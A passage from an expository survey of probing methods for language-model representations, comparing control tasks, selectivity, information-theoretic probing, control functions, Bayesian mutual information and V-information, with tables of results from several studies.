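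Hewitt and Liang also compared the mistakes of ten linear and ten MLP probes on tagging. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment". The linear probes were better at recognizing singular proper nouns ending in -s, such as "Systems" in a company name, which the MLPs often tagged as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLPs combined two separate cues, "proper noun" and "looks plural", into a distinction that ELMo had not made, but the experiment doesn't test this. If they are right, this is the same problem as with the multiplying probe in the same-sign example.

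### When selectivity changes the ranking of layers

Researchers had used probes to argue that ELMo's first layer represents part of speech better than its second. A linear probe is more accurate on layer 1 (97.2%, versus 96.6% on layer 2) but more selective on layer 2 (31.4, versus 26.0 on layer 1).

Layer 2 is more selective than layer 1, despite lower accuracy on the real task, because its control accuracy is 65.2% rather than 71.2%. That difference adds 6.0 points of selectivity, while the lower real-task accuracy subtracts only 0.6. The probe family is the same for both layers, so a difference in probe capacity cannot explain the gap. The layers differ in how easily a probe can tell which word a vector belongs to. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on layer 1 score higher because they rely on word identity, which is easier to read close to the input.

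That is plausible, but the numbers show only that word identity is more available in layer 1, not that the tagging probe used it. The reversal is also less general than the paper claims. The paper reports that layer 2 is more selective for every probe on both tasks, but in its table the bilinear probe's selectivity is 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2.

Comparing ELMo with an untrained network makes a stronger case for selectivity. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word embeddings through a recurrent network with random weights, which mixes in context but has not been trained. An MLP probe tagged 97.1% of words correctly from this network and 97.0% from ELMo's second layer, so accuracy alone gives no sign that the second layer had learned anything about part of speech. Selectivity was higher on the second layer than on the random network, at 8.8 versus 1.6 for the MLP probe and 31.4 versus 20.6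 for the linear probe. Probes on the second layer had less access to word identity and still did as well, so they probably used something that ELMo had learned.

### Is memorization the right thing to penalize?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probing needs baselines but object to this one. They point out that the ideal solver for a control task is a lookup table with no learned parameters. It returns the label that a word had in training, and guesses the most common label for new words. If a share *u* of test words is new and the most common label covers a share *m* of those, its accuracy is

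1 − *u*(1 − *m*).

If 3% of the test words are new and one label covers 15% of them, a probe can score about 97.5% on the control task by memorizing the label of each word seen in training and guessing that one label for the rest. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore means choosing probes that do poorly at trivial memorization.

Hewitt and Liang could accept this description, because they wanted a task that only memorization can solve. But the lookup table receives the words themselves, whereas a probe receives vectors and has to recover the word's identity from each one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, so low selectivity doesn't necessarily mean that the probe is too powerful.

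In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes for 12 properties on two Pythia language models, at 19 points during the models' training. Selectivity was negative at every point in both models for two of the properties: the distance between a word and the word it depends on, and the word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The probes were already linear, so replacing an MLP with a linear probe could not fix this. Wang and colleagues explain that a linear probe can easily read word identity from the activations, while distance and depth depend more on the rest of the sentence. Selectivity still rose steadily during training, a trend that a researcher would have missed by discarding every probe with negative selectivity.

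Pimentel and colleagues also question why probes should be penalized for memorization, since learning a language involves memorizing thousands of words. This objection is weaker. Speakers and language models do have to memorize words, but a probing study is meant to measure what the language model has learned, and a word-to-tag table in the probe's weights is something the probe learned from human annotations.

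The reply has a limit, because every probe has to learn something from the annotators' labels. Even if a model sorted words perfectly into nouns and verbs, the probe would still need examples to learn which group the annotators call nouns. Learning names for 45 groups takes far fewer facts than learning a tag for every word, but no sharp line separates naming groups from learning the task. Pimentel and colleagues go further, arguing that the two do not differ in terms of information.

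The objection about ambiguity is harder to answer. In real English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label. The control task is therefore easier than the real one because context doesn't matter, but harder because knowing one word's label doesn't help predict another's. Selectivity subtracts the control-task score from the real-task score as if the tasks differed only in whether the model could have learned the answers. The size of the difference therefore has no clear meaning, and nobody has derived a threshold above which a probe is selective enough.

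The control task can still be used to compare probes on the same vectors and the same task, because both kinds of mismatch are then the same for every probe. If two probes are equally accurate on the real task but one is much worse at the control task, there is good reason to prefer that less flexible probe. If the more flexible probe is also more accurate, as with dependency edges, we cannot tell from selectivity whether the extra accuracy came from the representation or from the labels. Pimentel and colleagues would choose the more accurate probe in every case. For the proper nouns ending in -s, they note that the MLPs made fewer errors overall, so in their view the linear probes gave the more misleading picture of ELMo.

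### Control tasks on newer models

Li and Subramani ran control tasks on their 25 models, giving each distinct word form a random class. For inflection, selectivity was between 40 and 60 percentage points across models and languages. For dictionary forms, it stayed close to zero, even in early layers where linear probes were 80 to 100% accurate. They conclude that surface correlations explain most of this accuracy.

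The near-zero result may partly reflect the task. Almost every word form belongs to a single dictionary form, so the real task is itself close to a lookup table. Selectivity would probably be low even for a model that grouped "walk" with "walked", as long as its vectors still distinguished the two words. Li and Subramani make the related point that task difficulty could explain part of the gap, since there are many more dictionary forms than inflectional categories.

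They also found that linear probes were more selective than MLPs on average, for both properties. For dictionary forms, the MLPs were more accurate but less selective, which repeats Hewitt and Liang's pattern on models of up to 8 billion parameters. For inflection, the difference varied a lot and was close to zero in some models. Since only the linear probe used ridge regression, the nonlinearity may not account for the whole difference.

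A control task can also show that a high probe score is uninformative. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies function vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to make it perform a task. When the task was naming an object's color, MLP probes had the right answer among their top ten guesses at least 82% of the time in all six models. But the control probes did as well or better. In the base Llama model, top-ten accuracy was 0.824 on the real task and 0.882 on the control. The paper suggests that a critic would ask about the distribution of labels. Presumably a few common colors cover most of the answers, so ten guesses would usually include the right one even without any information about the object. The high scores are therefore not evidence that the activations reveal color, but the control result does not show that the information is absent.

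Other studies check a probe's selectivity before the main experiment. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) report that an MLP probe on RoBERTa reached 96% accuracy on real tags and 63% on control tags. They accept the probe because a selectivity of 33 points is in line with earlier work. However, they trained the control probe for only as many steps as the real one. Random labels may take longer to learn, so this limit could have made the probe look more selective than it was.

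In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) built a control task for tagging six African languages and probed seven models with an MLP with 50 hidden units. Selectivity was positive at every layer for all the languages except Igbo. It was low in early layers, rose through the middle ones and dipped slightly at the end. They did not use control tasks for the other two properties, news topics and names of people and places. A control task assigns labels to words, but news topics belong to whole articles. Names can span several words, and it isn't obvious how to give such spans random labels consistently.

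Some researchers have adapted the method to whole sentences or questions by dropping the requirement of structure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a control task as one that "assigns random labels to inputs". *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, gives each multiple-choice question a random answer from A to D and treats any accuracy above chance as a sign of probe capacity. But if every question has its own random label, the training questions can't help a probe predict the labels of new ones. A probe of any size will score about 25% on held-out questions, so selectivity is real accuracy minus chance.

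*Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) uses a similar random-label control, which stayed near chance for all four models, and notes that the control "does not measure probe capacity". A control task measures capacity only if the same items appear in both training and test with the same labels. Even a word-based control can fail this condition. In some of the tasks that Wang and colleagues used, the probe predicts a statistic of a word or short word sequence, and no training item appears in the test set. The control probes did worse than a constant guess, so selectivity was higher than the real score.

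### Neighboring words and untrained networks

Control tasks change only the labels. An alternative is to keep the labels and change the representation, as Aduah and Meyer did for news topics and names, using networks with random weights as the baseline.

Zhang and Bowman had used the same idea in 2018. They trained recurrent networks on language modeling, translation and other tasks, and compared them with a network that kept its random initial weights. Their probe was an MLP with 1,000 hidden units, and they varied how many labeled sentences it trained on. The table compares tagging accuracy for the first layer of the untrained network, the first layer of their best language model, and the lookup table.

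| Share of labeled sentences | Lookup table | Untrained network | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 96.7 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.0 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

With all the labels, the untrained network is only about three points behind the trained model. It has learned nothing about English, so the probe must have learned the tagging rules from the labels. With 1% of the labels, the untrained network falls below the lookup table, while the trained model loses only two points. Zhang and Bowman guessed that the probe memorizes combinations of neighboring words and their tags. To check that the untrained network supplies the necessary information, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from a single vector, and the untrained network did better than every trained one. The trained models' advantage in tagging therefore doesn't come from better access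 to the exact neighboring words.

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, repeated the neighboring-word test on BERT and ELMo, using a probe with 64 hidden units and a vocabulary of 8,282 words. From a single BERT vector, the probe identified the next word 62.3% of the time at the best layer and the previous word 51.2% of the time. It identified words two positions away 24.2% of the time and words three positions away 14.7% of the time. With ELMo's best layer, it identified each immediate neighbor about 44% of the time. Kunz and Kuhlmann consider these figures conservative, since a probe that mistakes a neighbor for a similar word may still have the information it needs for tagging.

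Researchers often give a probe one vector at a time so that it cannot work out a word's role from the rest of the sentence. These results undermine that precaution, because the vector already contains much of the nearby text. Kunz and Kuhlmann propose requiring every probing study to rule out the "context-only hypothesis", that the probe uses only the identities of neighboring words.

Control tasks cannot rule out that a probe learned its grammar from the labels. In a control task, the neighboring words have no bearing on the answer, so the score does not show how well the probe can use them. Even a linear probe could learn to raise the noun score when the previous word is "a" or "the", and the verb score when it is "they". A few such rules would resolve many ambiguous words. The probe would need few weights and would be very bad at memorizing random tags for thousands of words, so it would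 be highly selective even though it had learned these rules from the labels.

Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that comparisons with untrained networks cannot settle the matter either. A trained model may compress the context better than an untrained one, or keep different parts of it, and this could help a probe even if the model contained nothing like a part of speech. Zhang and Bowman's neighboring-word test makes one version of this explanation unlikely, but it measures only whether a probe can recover the exact word.

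The remaining defense is to restrict the probe until it is too weak to learn the task. If a layer contains the structure, its advantage over plain word embeddings should grow as the probe gets weaker. Kunz and Kuhlmann tested this on two dependency tasks by comparing BERT's sixth layer with its input embeddings, which contain almost no context. They reduced the hidden layer from 64 units to one, and the training set from 4,096 examples to 64. With very few hidden units, the two layers performed almost equally well. With fewer than about 500 to 1,000 examples, depending on the task, the input embeddings did better. Kunz and Kuhlmann think the weakest probes relied on simple clues, such as the word "the", which are easier to spot in the input embeddings.

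This seems to contradict Zhang and Bowman, whose trained model improved relative to the baseline as labels became scarce. But their smallest training set, about 400 sentences or several thousand labeled words, was larger than Kunz and Kuhlmann's largest. The baselines also differ, since an untrained network mixes each word's identity with its context, while input embeddings keep the two separate. The effect of restricting a probe thus depends on how severely the researcher restricts it and on what is easy to extract from the baseline.

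Which representation a probe ranks higher can depend on the length of the vectors. When Kunz and Kuhlmann joined each of ELMo's word embeddings to a copy of itself, which adds no information, the embeddings overtook ELMo's first layer for training sets of up to about 2,000 examples. With the full training set, the copy made almost no difference (72.9% against 72.7%), and the first layer was well ahead at 85.7%. They conclude that restricted probes can show how easily a classifier learns a task from the available features, but not whether the model had already represented the linguistic structure.

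## The argument for the most powerful probe

Hewitt and Liang were willing to give up a little accuracy for a probe that is bad at memorizing. Pimentel and colleagues argued that researchers should never make that trade. In their view, a probe measures how much information a representation carries about a property, so the probe with the best score gives the best measurement, however complex it is. But they also proved, awkwardly for their own position, that under an assumption they consider mild, researchers would learn nothing about the model from a perfect measurement.

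### Why the best score gives the best estimate

Let *T* be the part-of-speech tag of a word picked at random, and *R* the vector that the model computes for that word. Entropy measures how uncertain the tag is before anyone looks at the vector:

H(*T*) = −Σ p(*t*) log₂ p(*t*)

Two equally likely tags give 1 bit, and sixteen give 4 bits. In the English data that Pimentel and colleagues used, some of the 16 tags are much more common than others, so the entropy is 3.61 bits. The conditional entropy H(*T* | *R*) is the average uncertainty that remains for an ideal reader, who sees the vector and knows the true probability of every tag given that vector. Mutual information is the difference:

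I(*T*; *R*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *R*)

Nobody knows the true probabilities p(*t* | *r*). A probe offers its own estimate, q(*t* | *r*), and its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q(*t* | *r*) over real examples. Since −log₂ q equals −log₂ p + log₂(p/q), the average splits into two parts:

cross-entropy = H(*T* | *R*) + KL(p ‖ q)

The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the number of extra bits that the probe pays on average for getting the probabilities wrong. It is zero if the probe's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise. The cross-entropy is therefore never below H(*T* | *R*), which gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

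I(*T*; *R*) ≥ H(*T*) − cross-entropy

If two probes use the same vectors, the one with the lower cross-entropy gives the higher bound. Neither bound can exceed the true value, so the higher one is closer to it.

In the same-sign example, the true mutual information is 1 bit. The best linear probe has a cross-entropy of 1 bit, so its bound is 0, while the product probe's bound is about 0.99. The line that classifies three of the four points correctly has a bound of −0.44. The argument therefore supports choosing the probe with the lowest cross-entropy, which gives the tightest bound but may not be the most accurate.

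The bound holds only on fresh test data, and the sample size limits how large a bound anyone can establish. McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that a lower bound that holds with high confidence for every possible distribution cannot grow faster than the logarithm of the number of samples. This matters little for tags, because a tag with 16 possible values carries at most 4 bits, but it would matter for a property with far more possible values.

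Pimentel and colleagues argue for using the probe that scores best. This may not be the largest probe, because with limited data a large probe may overfit and score worse than a small one. For each estimate in their experiments, they trained 50 MLPs with random sizes and dropout rates and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data. Belinkov, though, describes their advice as using the most complex probe, and they do head one paragraph "Bigger Probes are Better".

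Other researchers have adopted the bound. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) reports it as a percentage of the property's entropy. It also reports accuracy, which can mislead when some labels are much more common than others. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) uses such bounds to explain the effects of probe capacity and linear separability in speech models.

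### The two premises

The mathematics is sound, but the advice to ignore complexity needs two further premises. The first is that the aim of probing is to measure mutual information, which Pimentel and colleagues call the "natural operationalization" of how much a representation encodes. This aim fits only the weakest of the four claims researchers make from probe scores, that the property is present. A researcher who wants to know whether a property is easy to extract, or whether the model stores it as a direction, has no reason to accept this premise.

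The second premise is that the only thing that matters about a probe is how tight its bound is. This is why Pimentel and colleagues reject Hewitt and Liang's question of whether the representation encodes linguistic structure or the probe has learned the task. If a probe can learn the task from the vectors, then the vectors contain enough information to do it, which is all that matters for measuring mutual information. Even if the probe multiplies *a* by *b* to test whether they match, the information was already in *a* and *b*.

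Someone who accepts the first premise can still doubt the second. Researchers usually compare representations, such as two layers or a trained and an untrained model, and the difference between two lower bounds is not a lower bound. One representation can score higher merely because its probe is closer to perfect. This problem appears in the experiments of Pimentel and colleagues.

### A sentence contains as much as its vectors

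The data-processing inequality, which Alain and Bengio applied to the layers of image networks, also applies to a language model as a whole. A model computes its vectors from the sentence *S* and nothing else. It cannot add information about the sentence's syntax, so

I(*T*; *S*) ≥ I(*T*; BERT(*S*)).

Pimentel and colleagues then assume that every word in every sentence gets a vector that no other word in any sentence gets. In that case the vectors identify the sentence, and some function BERT⁻¹ turns them back into it. Applying that function is another processing step, which cannot add information either:

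I(*T*; BERT(*S*)) ≥ I(*T*; BERT⁻¹(BERT(*S*))) = I(*T*; *S*)

BERT's vectors contain at least as much information about syntax as the sentence does, and the sentence contains at least as much as the vectors, so the two amounts are equal.

The proof does not depend on what BERT learned. If an untrained network gives every sentence different vectors, those vectors have the same mutual information with the tags as BERT's do. The same is true of every layer at which the vectors stay distinct. Perfect probes would give the same number for all of them, and that number would measure how well a sentence determines its tags, which is a fact about English. This is a mathematical form of the problem of decoding from the retina.

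### Is every vector unique?

The 2020 paper only briefly defends its assumption that each sentence gets a unique vector. Pimentel and colleagues consider the chance of two sentences sharing a vector infinitesimal, because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors. They add that vectors drawn at random from a Gaussian would never repeat. But a model's vectors are not drawn at random. A network that ignored its input would give every sentence the same vector, however many vectors were available. The counting argument therefore shows only that unique vectors are possible, which is weaker than the assumption.

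In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that decoder-only transformers, the type of model that includes GPT-2 and Llama, give different prompts different last-token vectors with probability one. Their proof treats the distance between two prompts' vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, such as a curve on a sheet of paper. For any two different prompts, Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights that give them different vectors, so the function is not zero everywhere. Randomly initialized weights therefore have zero probability of giving the two prompts the same vector. They also show that gradient descent cannot move a spread-out distribution of weights onto a set of measure zero, so the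 vectors remain distinct after any finite number of training steps.

They also compared 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions at any layer of any trained model they tested. The closest pair in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001 apart, a thousand times their threshold for a collision.

The theorem doesn't cover BERT, which reads a sentence in both directions. For the models it does cover, the assumption is false as Pimentel and colleagues state it. A decoder-only model computes each word's vector from that word and the ones before it, so "walk" has the same vector in "they walk home" and "they walk away". Their result therefore needs restating for these models. The vectors of a whole sentence contain as much information as the sentence, but a single word's vector contains only as much as the text up to and including that word. In "the old man the boats",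 the vector for "man" cannot reflect "the boats", the words that reveal that "man" is a verb.

Computers also store numbers with finite precision, which the 2020 paper sets aside in a footnote. A vector of 768 numbers with 16 bits each can take at most 2¹²²⁸⁸ values. That is far more than the number of sentences ever written, but a model with no limit on sentence length would still have to reuse some vectors. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) tested the effect of precision on up to 100,000 texts, using Llama 3 and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. He found no collisions at full precision or after rounding the activations to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a few, mostly in deep layers. He notes that 100,000 texts are a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, so the absence of collisions supports uniqueness but does not prove it.

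The assumption is therefore probably true for the sentences in a probing dataset. Finite data is a more serious limit, because an inverse function can exist even if no probe can learn it. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, without error, from the vectors at one layer of GPT-2 Small. But the algorithm uses the model itself. At each position, it runs the model on candidate tokens and keeps the one whose vector matches. A probe has only labeled examples, and the theorem does not indicate how many it would need.

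Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing." This strengthens the case against treating a failed probe as evidence that information is absent, at least for information determined by the preceding text. It also weakens the first premise, since a researcher who already knows the information is present doesn't need a probe to detect it.

The same assumption causes problems for researchers who intervene on activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied experiments that test whether a network implements a given algorithm by mapping its activations onto the algorithm's variables. They prove that if the map can be any invertible function, and a few other conditions hold, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. In their experiments, nonlinear maps perfectly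 aligned an algorithm with randomly initialized language models, which could not do the task. They compare this to the debate about probe complexity, which they say "was never solved by the probing literature".

### Control functions and gain

Pimentel and colleagues propose replacing control tasks with control functions, which keep the real labels but replace each vector with something that contains less information. The control functions in their experiments first recover the word from its contextual vector, then look up a fixed vector for that word, so "love" gets the same vector as a noun and as a verb. In practice, the researcher already has the text and can skip the first step.

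The gain is the information lost in the replacement:

gain = I(*T*; *R*) − I(*T*; c(*R*)) = H(*T* | c(*R*)) − H(*T* | *R*)

Here c(*R*) is the output of the control function. The data-processing inequality implies that the gain cannot be negative. If the control function preserves the word's identity and the probes are perfect, the gain equals the information that the rest of the sentence adds about the tag once the word is known. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that this is again a fact about the language.

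They estimated the gain by training one probe on each representation and subtracting the cross-entropies. The main baseline was fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector learned from a large amount of text. The contextual vectors came from multilingual BERT, and the labels from treebanks in eleven languages. The two tasks were tagging and dependency labeling, in which the probe takes the vectors of a word and the word it depends on and predicts the relation between them, such as subject or object. The table gives cross-entropies in bits and the gain as a percentage of the total entropy H(*T*).

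| Language | Training words (tagging) | Tags: fastText | BERT | Gain | Dependency labels: fastText | BERT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 72,869 | 0.29 | 0.36 | −2.0% | 0.75 | 0.62 | 3.1% |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.5% | 0.59 | 0.42 | 4.1% |
| English | 203,762 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 4.4% | 1.00 | 0.45 | 12.2% |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 0.19 | 0.25 | −2.0% | 0.72 | 0.62 | 2.2% |
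| Indonesian | 97,495 | 0.35 | 0.38 | −0.8% | 1.13 | 0.77 | 8.6% |
| Korean | 295,899 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 8.8% | 0.76 | 0.40 | 8.7% |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 4.4% | 1.65 | 1.39 | 6.5% |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 0.47 | 0.58 | −3.5% | 1.23 | 1.17 | 1.6% |
| Telugu | 5,082 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.1% | 1.31 | 1.09 | 6.2% |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 0.23 | 0.36 | −4.2% | 1.17 | 1.12 | 1.2% |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 2.8% | 0.93 | 0.63 | 8.0% |

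On tagging, BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages. On dependency labels, it beat fastText in all eleven, by at most 12% (in English). Pimentel and colleagues conclude that multilingual BERT does not seem to encode much more syntax than a simple baseline, and that tagging is a poor test because most words are not very ambiguous.

The gains look small partly because of the choice of denominator. In English, fastText leaves 1.00 of the 4.48 bits of uncertainty about the dependency label, and BERT removes 0.55 bits of what remains. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), which deals with numerical targets, divides what a representation adds to a baseline by the headroom, which is how much more the full input determines about the target than the baseline does. Measured that way, BERT would cover at least 55% of the headroom in English, but only about 4% in Turkish if the sentence fully determines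 the label.

### Gains that theory forbids

Six of the tagging gains are negative, although the true gain cannot be. Each cross-entropy includes its own probe's KL error, so

estimated gain = true gain + (fastText probe's error − BERT probe's error).

The estimated gain in Turkish is −0.13 bits. The true gain is at least zero, so the BERT probe must be at least 0.13 bits further from perfect than the fastText probe, leaving aside sampling error in the test set. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative estimate to the finite training sets. But the amount of data alone does not explain the pattern, since the estimated gain is positive in Marathi with about 3,000 training words and negative in Finnish with over 160,000.

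Another result in the same experiment conflicts with the theory. As a second baseline, the researchers gave each word its own vector, which started out random and was trained with the probe. A fastText vector is a function of the word, so it cannot contain more information than the word's identity. Yet in Basque the cross-entropy was 0.80 bits with the second baseline and 0.29 with fastText. A probe that starts from random vectors has to learn about each word from the treebank and can only guess at words it wasn't trained on, while fastText vectors already place similar words near each other.

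Such differences between probes can easily exceed the gain a researcher wants to measure. In Basque, BERT looks 14% better than word identity with the second baseline, but 2% worse with the fastText baseline. Pimentel and colleagues recognize the problem. Their argument for powerful probes, the best known, rests on information, but they end by advising researchers to concentrate on ease of extraction instead of information or probe size. They do not define ease of extraction themselves, though they note that counting a probe's layers would not be enough.

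### Are control tasks and control functions equivalent?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, came to Hewitt and Liang's defense. They rearrange the earlier equations as

cross-entropy = H(*T*) − I(*T*; *R*) + KL(p ‖ q).

A low cross-entropy can thus come from high mutual information or a small KL error. Zhu and Rudzicz take high mutual information to mean that the representation is rich in knowledge and a small KL error to mean that the probe has learned the task, so they consider the distinction valid.

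The equation is correct, but it does not separate the two cases as Hewitt and Liang wanted. In the same-sign example, the product probe has both high mutual information and almost no KL error, yet we still cannot tell whether the model ever compared *a* with *b*. Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that cross-entropy alone is not enough for choosing a probe. But if the representation is fixed, so is the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest cross-entropy also has the smallest KL error. Pimentel and colleagues' rule therefore still holds for estimating mutual information.

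The main result of the paper is that the two kinds of control amount to nearly the same criterion. Zhu and Rudzicz measure selectivity in cross-entropy instead of accuracy, subtracting the loss on the real task from the loss on the control task. Each criterion then approximates an amount of information, with an error of the form

KL error on the real task − KL error on the control,

plus a constant in the case of the control task. They go on to show that the two errors differ only by terms that depend on the labels and the randomization, if the randomization is perfect. For a control task, this means that the random labels are independent of the representation. For a control function, it means that the randomized vectors reveal nothing about the real tag.

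Neither condition holds in the experiments they want to reconcile. Hewitt and Liang's random tags are fixed for each word type, so any vector that identifies the word also determines its tag. As a further control, Pimentel and colleagues gave each word a fixed random vector, and these vectors reduced uncertainty about English tags from 3.61 bits to 0.72.

Zhu and Rudzicz also tested directly whether the two criteria agree, using more than 10,000 combinations of settings for probes that tag English, French and Spanish from multilingual BERT. They ranked the combinations by selectivity and by gain and computed Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. These correlations are weak, and a researcher who switched criteria could easily end up with a different probe. Zhu and Rudzicz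 describe the criteria as highly correlated because the figures are similar to the correlations between accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion, but those are also weak, between 0.06 and 0.18.

The two criteria did agree on some rules of thumb. Stopping training before about 24,000 steps made probes worse, and a small weight penalty helped. Smaller probes were generally better, but without a weight penalty, probes with one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units did better than linear ones on both criteria.

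### A reader with limited data

In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), Pimentel and Cotterell criticize the earlier paper, which they helped write, for considering only what happens with unlimited data. With unlimited data, they write, "there is no point in using pre-trained functions", since a learner could work directly from the sentence.

They replace the ideal reader with a Bayesian agent, a learner that starts with prior beliefs about how vectors relate to tags and updates them on a dataset *d*. Bayesian mutual information is the improvement that the vectors bring to this agent's predictions:

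I_θ(*R* → *T* | *d*) = H_θ(*T* | *d*) − H_θ(*T* | *R*, *d*)

Both terms are cross-entropies, in which the predictions come from the agent's beliefs and each case is weighted by its true probability. Under ordinary mutual information, further processing cannot add information. Pimentel and Cotterell prove that it can under their measure.

The same-sign example shows why. Suppose the agent counts how often each label has appeared with each input, starting every count at one so that its initial predictions are 50%. It has seen two examples, (+1, +1) with the label "same" and (+1, −1) with the label "different". If its input is the pair (*a*, *b*), it gives the right answer a probability of 2/3 for the two pairs it has seen and 1/2 for the other two. Its average cross-entropy is 0.79 bits, compared with 1 bit without any input, so the pair provides 0.21 bits of information. If its input is instead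 the product *ab*, it has seen each possible value once, so it gives the right answer a probability of 2/3 every time, and the input provides 0.42 bits. Multiplying *a* and *b* doubles the information available to this agent, although the ordinary mutual information is 1 bit in both cases.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, address a more general form of the same puzzle. Deterministic processing cannot add information in Shannon's sense, yet AlphaZero learned superhuman play from only the rules of its games and a short training algorithm. Their solution also depends on the observer, but they limit the observer's computation instead of its data. Epiplexity is their measure of how much structure such an observer can learn.

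An input can also make a Bayesian agent's predictions worse. Suppose that two variables are independent coin flips, but the agent starts out believing that they match two-thirds of the time. Its average loss is 1.08 bits when it predicts one coin from the other and 1 bit when it ignores the other coin, so the information is negative. Here the negative value correctly describes an agent that would do better without the input, whereas under the 2020 framework a negative value is an error.

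Pimentel and Cotterell measured how this quantity changes with the amount of labeled data, from a single example to a full treebank, in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. In English, ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, provided the most information when data was plentiful. In the other three languages, multilingual BERT was about as informative as fastText. When dependency-labeling data was scarce in English, BERT and similar models provided negative information, while fastText already provided positive information. Pimentel and Cotterell explain that a learner with weak prior beliefs easily overfits when it sees only a few long vectors.

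Their measure limits the learner's knowledge of the task, which they present as an alternative to limiting the probe's complexity. The researcher still has to choose the kind of learner. They used linear and MLP probes with a weak prior on the weights, and a stronger prior might well have removed the negative values. The choice of family still matters with more data. Under certain conditions, the measure converges to the ordinary mutual information if the learner's family of functions includes the true one, and otherwise to V-information, the amount of information that the family can use. In the same-sign example, that amount is zero for a linear learner given *a* and *b*, no matter how much data it sees.

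## Measuring how easily information can be extracted

Pimentel and colleagues ended their case for powerful probes by advising researchers to study ease of extraction, but they did not define it. Others have defined it by what a limited model can predict, by the number of bits needed to send the labels, by the trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity, and by the probability of the labels under a family of probes. Each definition gives a number, but that number still depends on something the researcher chooses beforehand, which is not always a single probe.

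### Information for a limited reader

An encrypted message has high mutual information with the sender's plans because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but anyone else learns almost nothing from it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) therefore defines information relative to a set V of functions, called a predictive family, that the reader may use. Each function in V takes an input, or no input, and returns a probability for every label.

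Let *R* be the representation and *Z* the property. The V-entropy of *Z* given *R* is the lowest cross-entropy that the functions in V can reach or approach:

H_V(*Z* | *R*) = inf over *g* in V of the average of −log₂ *g*(*z* | *r*)

V-information is the amount by which the input lowers this figure:

I_V(*R* → *Z*) = H_V(*Z*) − H_V(*Z* | *R*)

Here H_V(*Z*) is the lowest cross-entropy a probe in V can achieve without any input. V must allow a probe to ignore the input, which linear and MLP probes can do by setting the relevant weights to zero. This condition ensures that V-information is never negative.

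In the same-sign example, guessing without input gives a loss of 1 bit. No linear logistic probe improves on that, so the V-information for linear probes is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If V contains the probes that multiply *a* by *b*, the loss approaches zero as the weight on the product grows, and the V-information is 1 bit. If a later layer computes *ab* and stores it as a third number, the V-information for linear probes rises from 0 to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit. Unlike mutual information, V-information can therefore reflect computation that a model has done between two layers.

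Several familiar measures are special cases of V-information. If V contains every function, V-information is mutual information. If V contains linear regressions with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, it is proportional to the variance that the regression explains, which is R² times the total variance.

Xu and colleagues also bound the error of an estimate from a finite sample. One part of the bound grows with how well the functions in V can fit random noise, so a richer family needs more data. The other part depends on the sample size and on how extreme the probabilities can be. With 40,000 labeled words and no probability below 0.7%, this second part is about 0.18 bits at 90% confidence. The bound is a worst-case guarantee and real errors are usually smaller, but many differences between layers are also smaller than the bound.

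The theory gives no reason to prefer one V to another. An MLP family that contains all linear probes always has at least as much V-information as the linear family, so choosing V for the highest value would lead back to mutual information. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, tell researchers to choose V "for theory-external reasons" and treat it as a hypothesis about how the model encodes the property, which makes the choice explicit. A property can have zero bits of V-information for a linear probe and one bit for a probe that can multiply. Both values are correct, so someone who wants to know whether the property is easy to extract still has to decide which probe's abilities count as ordinary. V-information also ignores how many examples the probe needs to find the right function.

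### What a representation adds to a baseline

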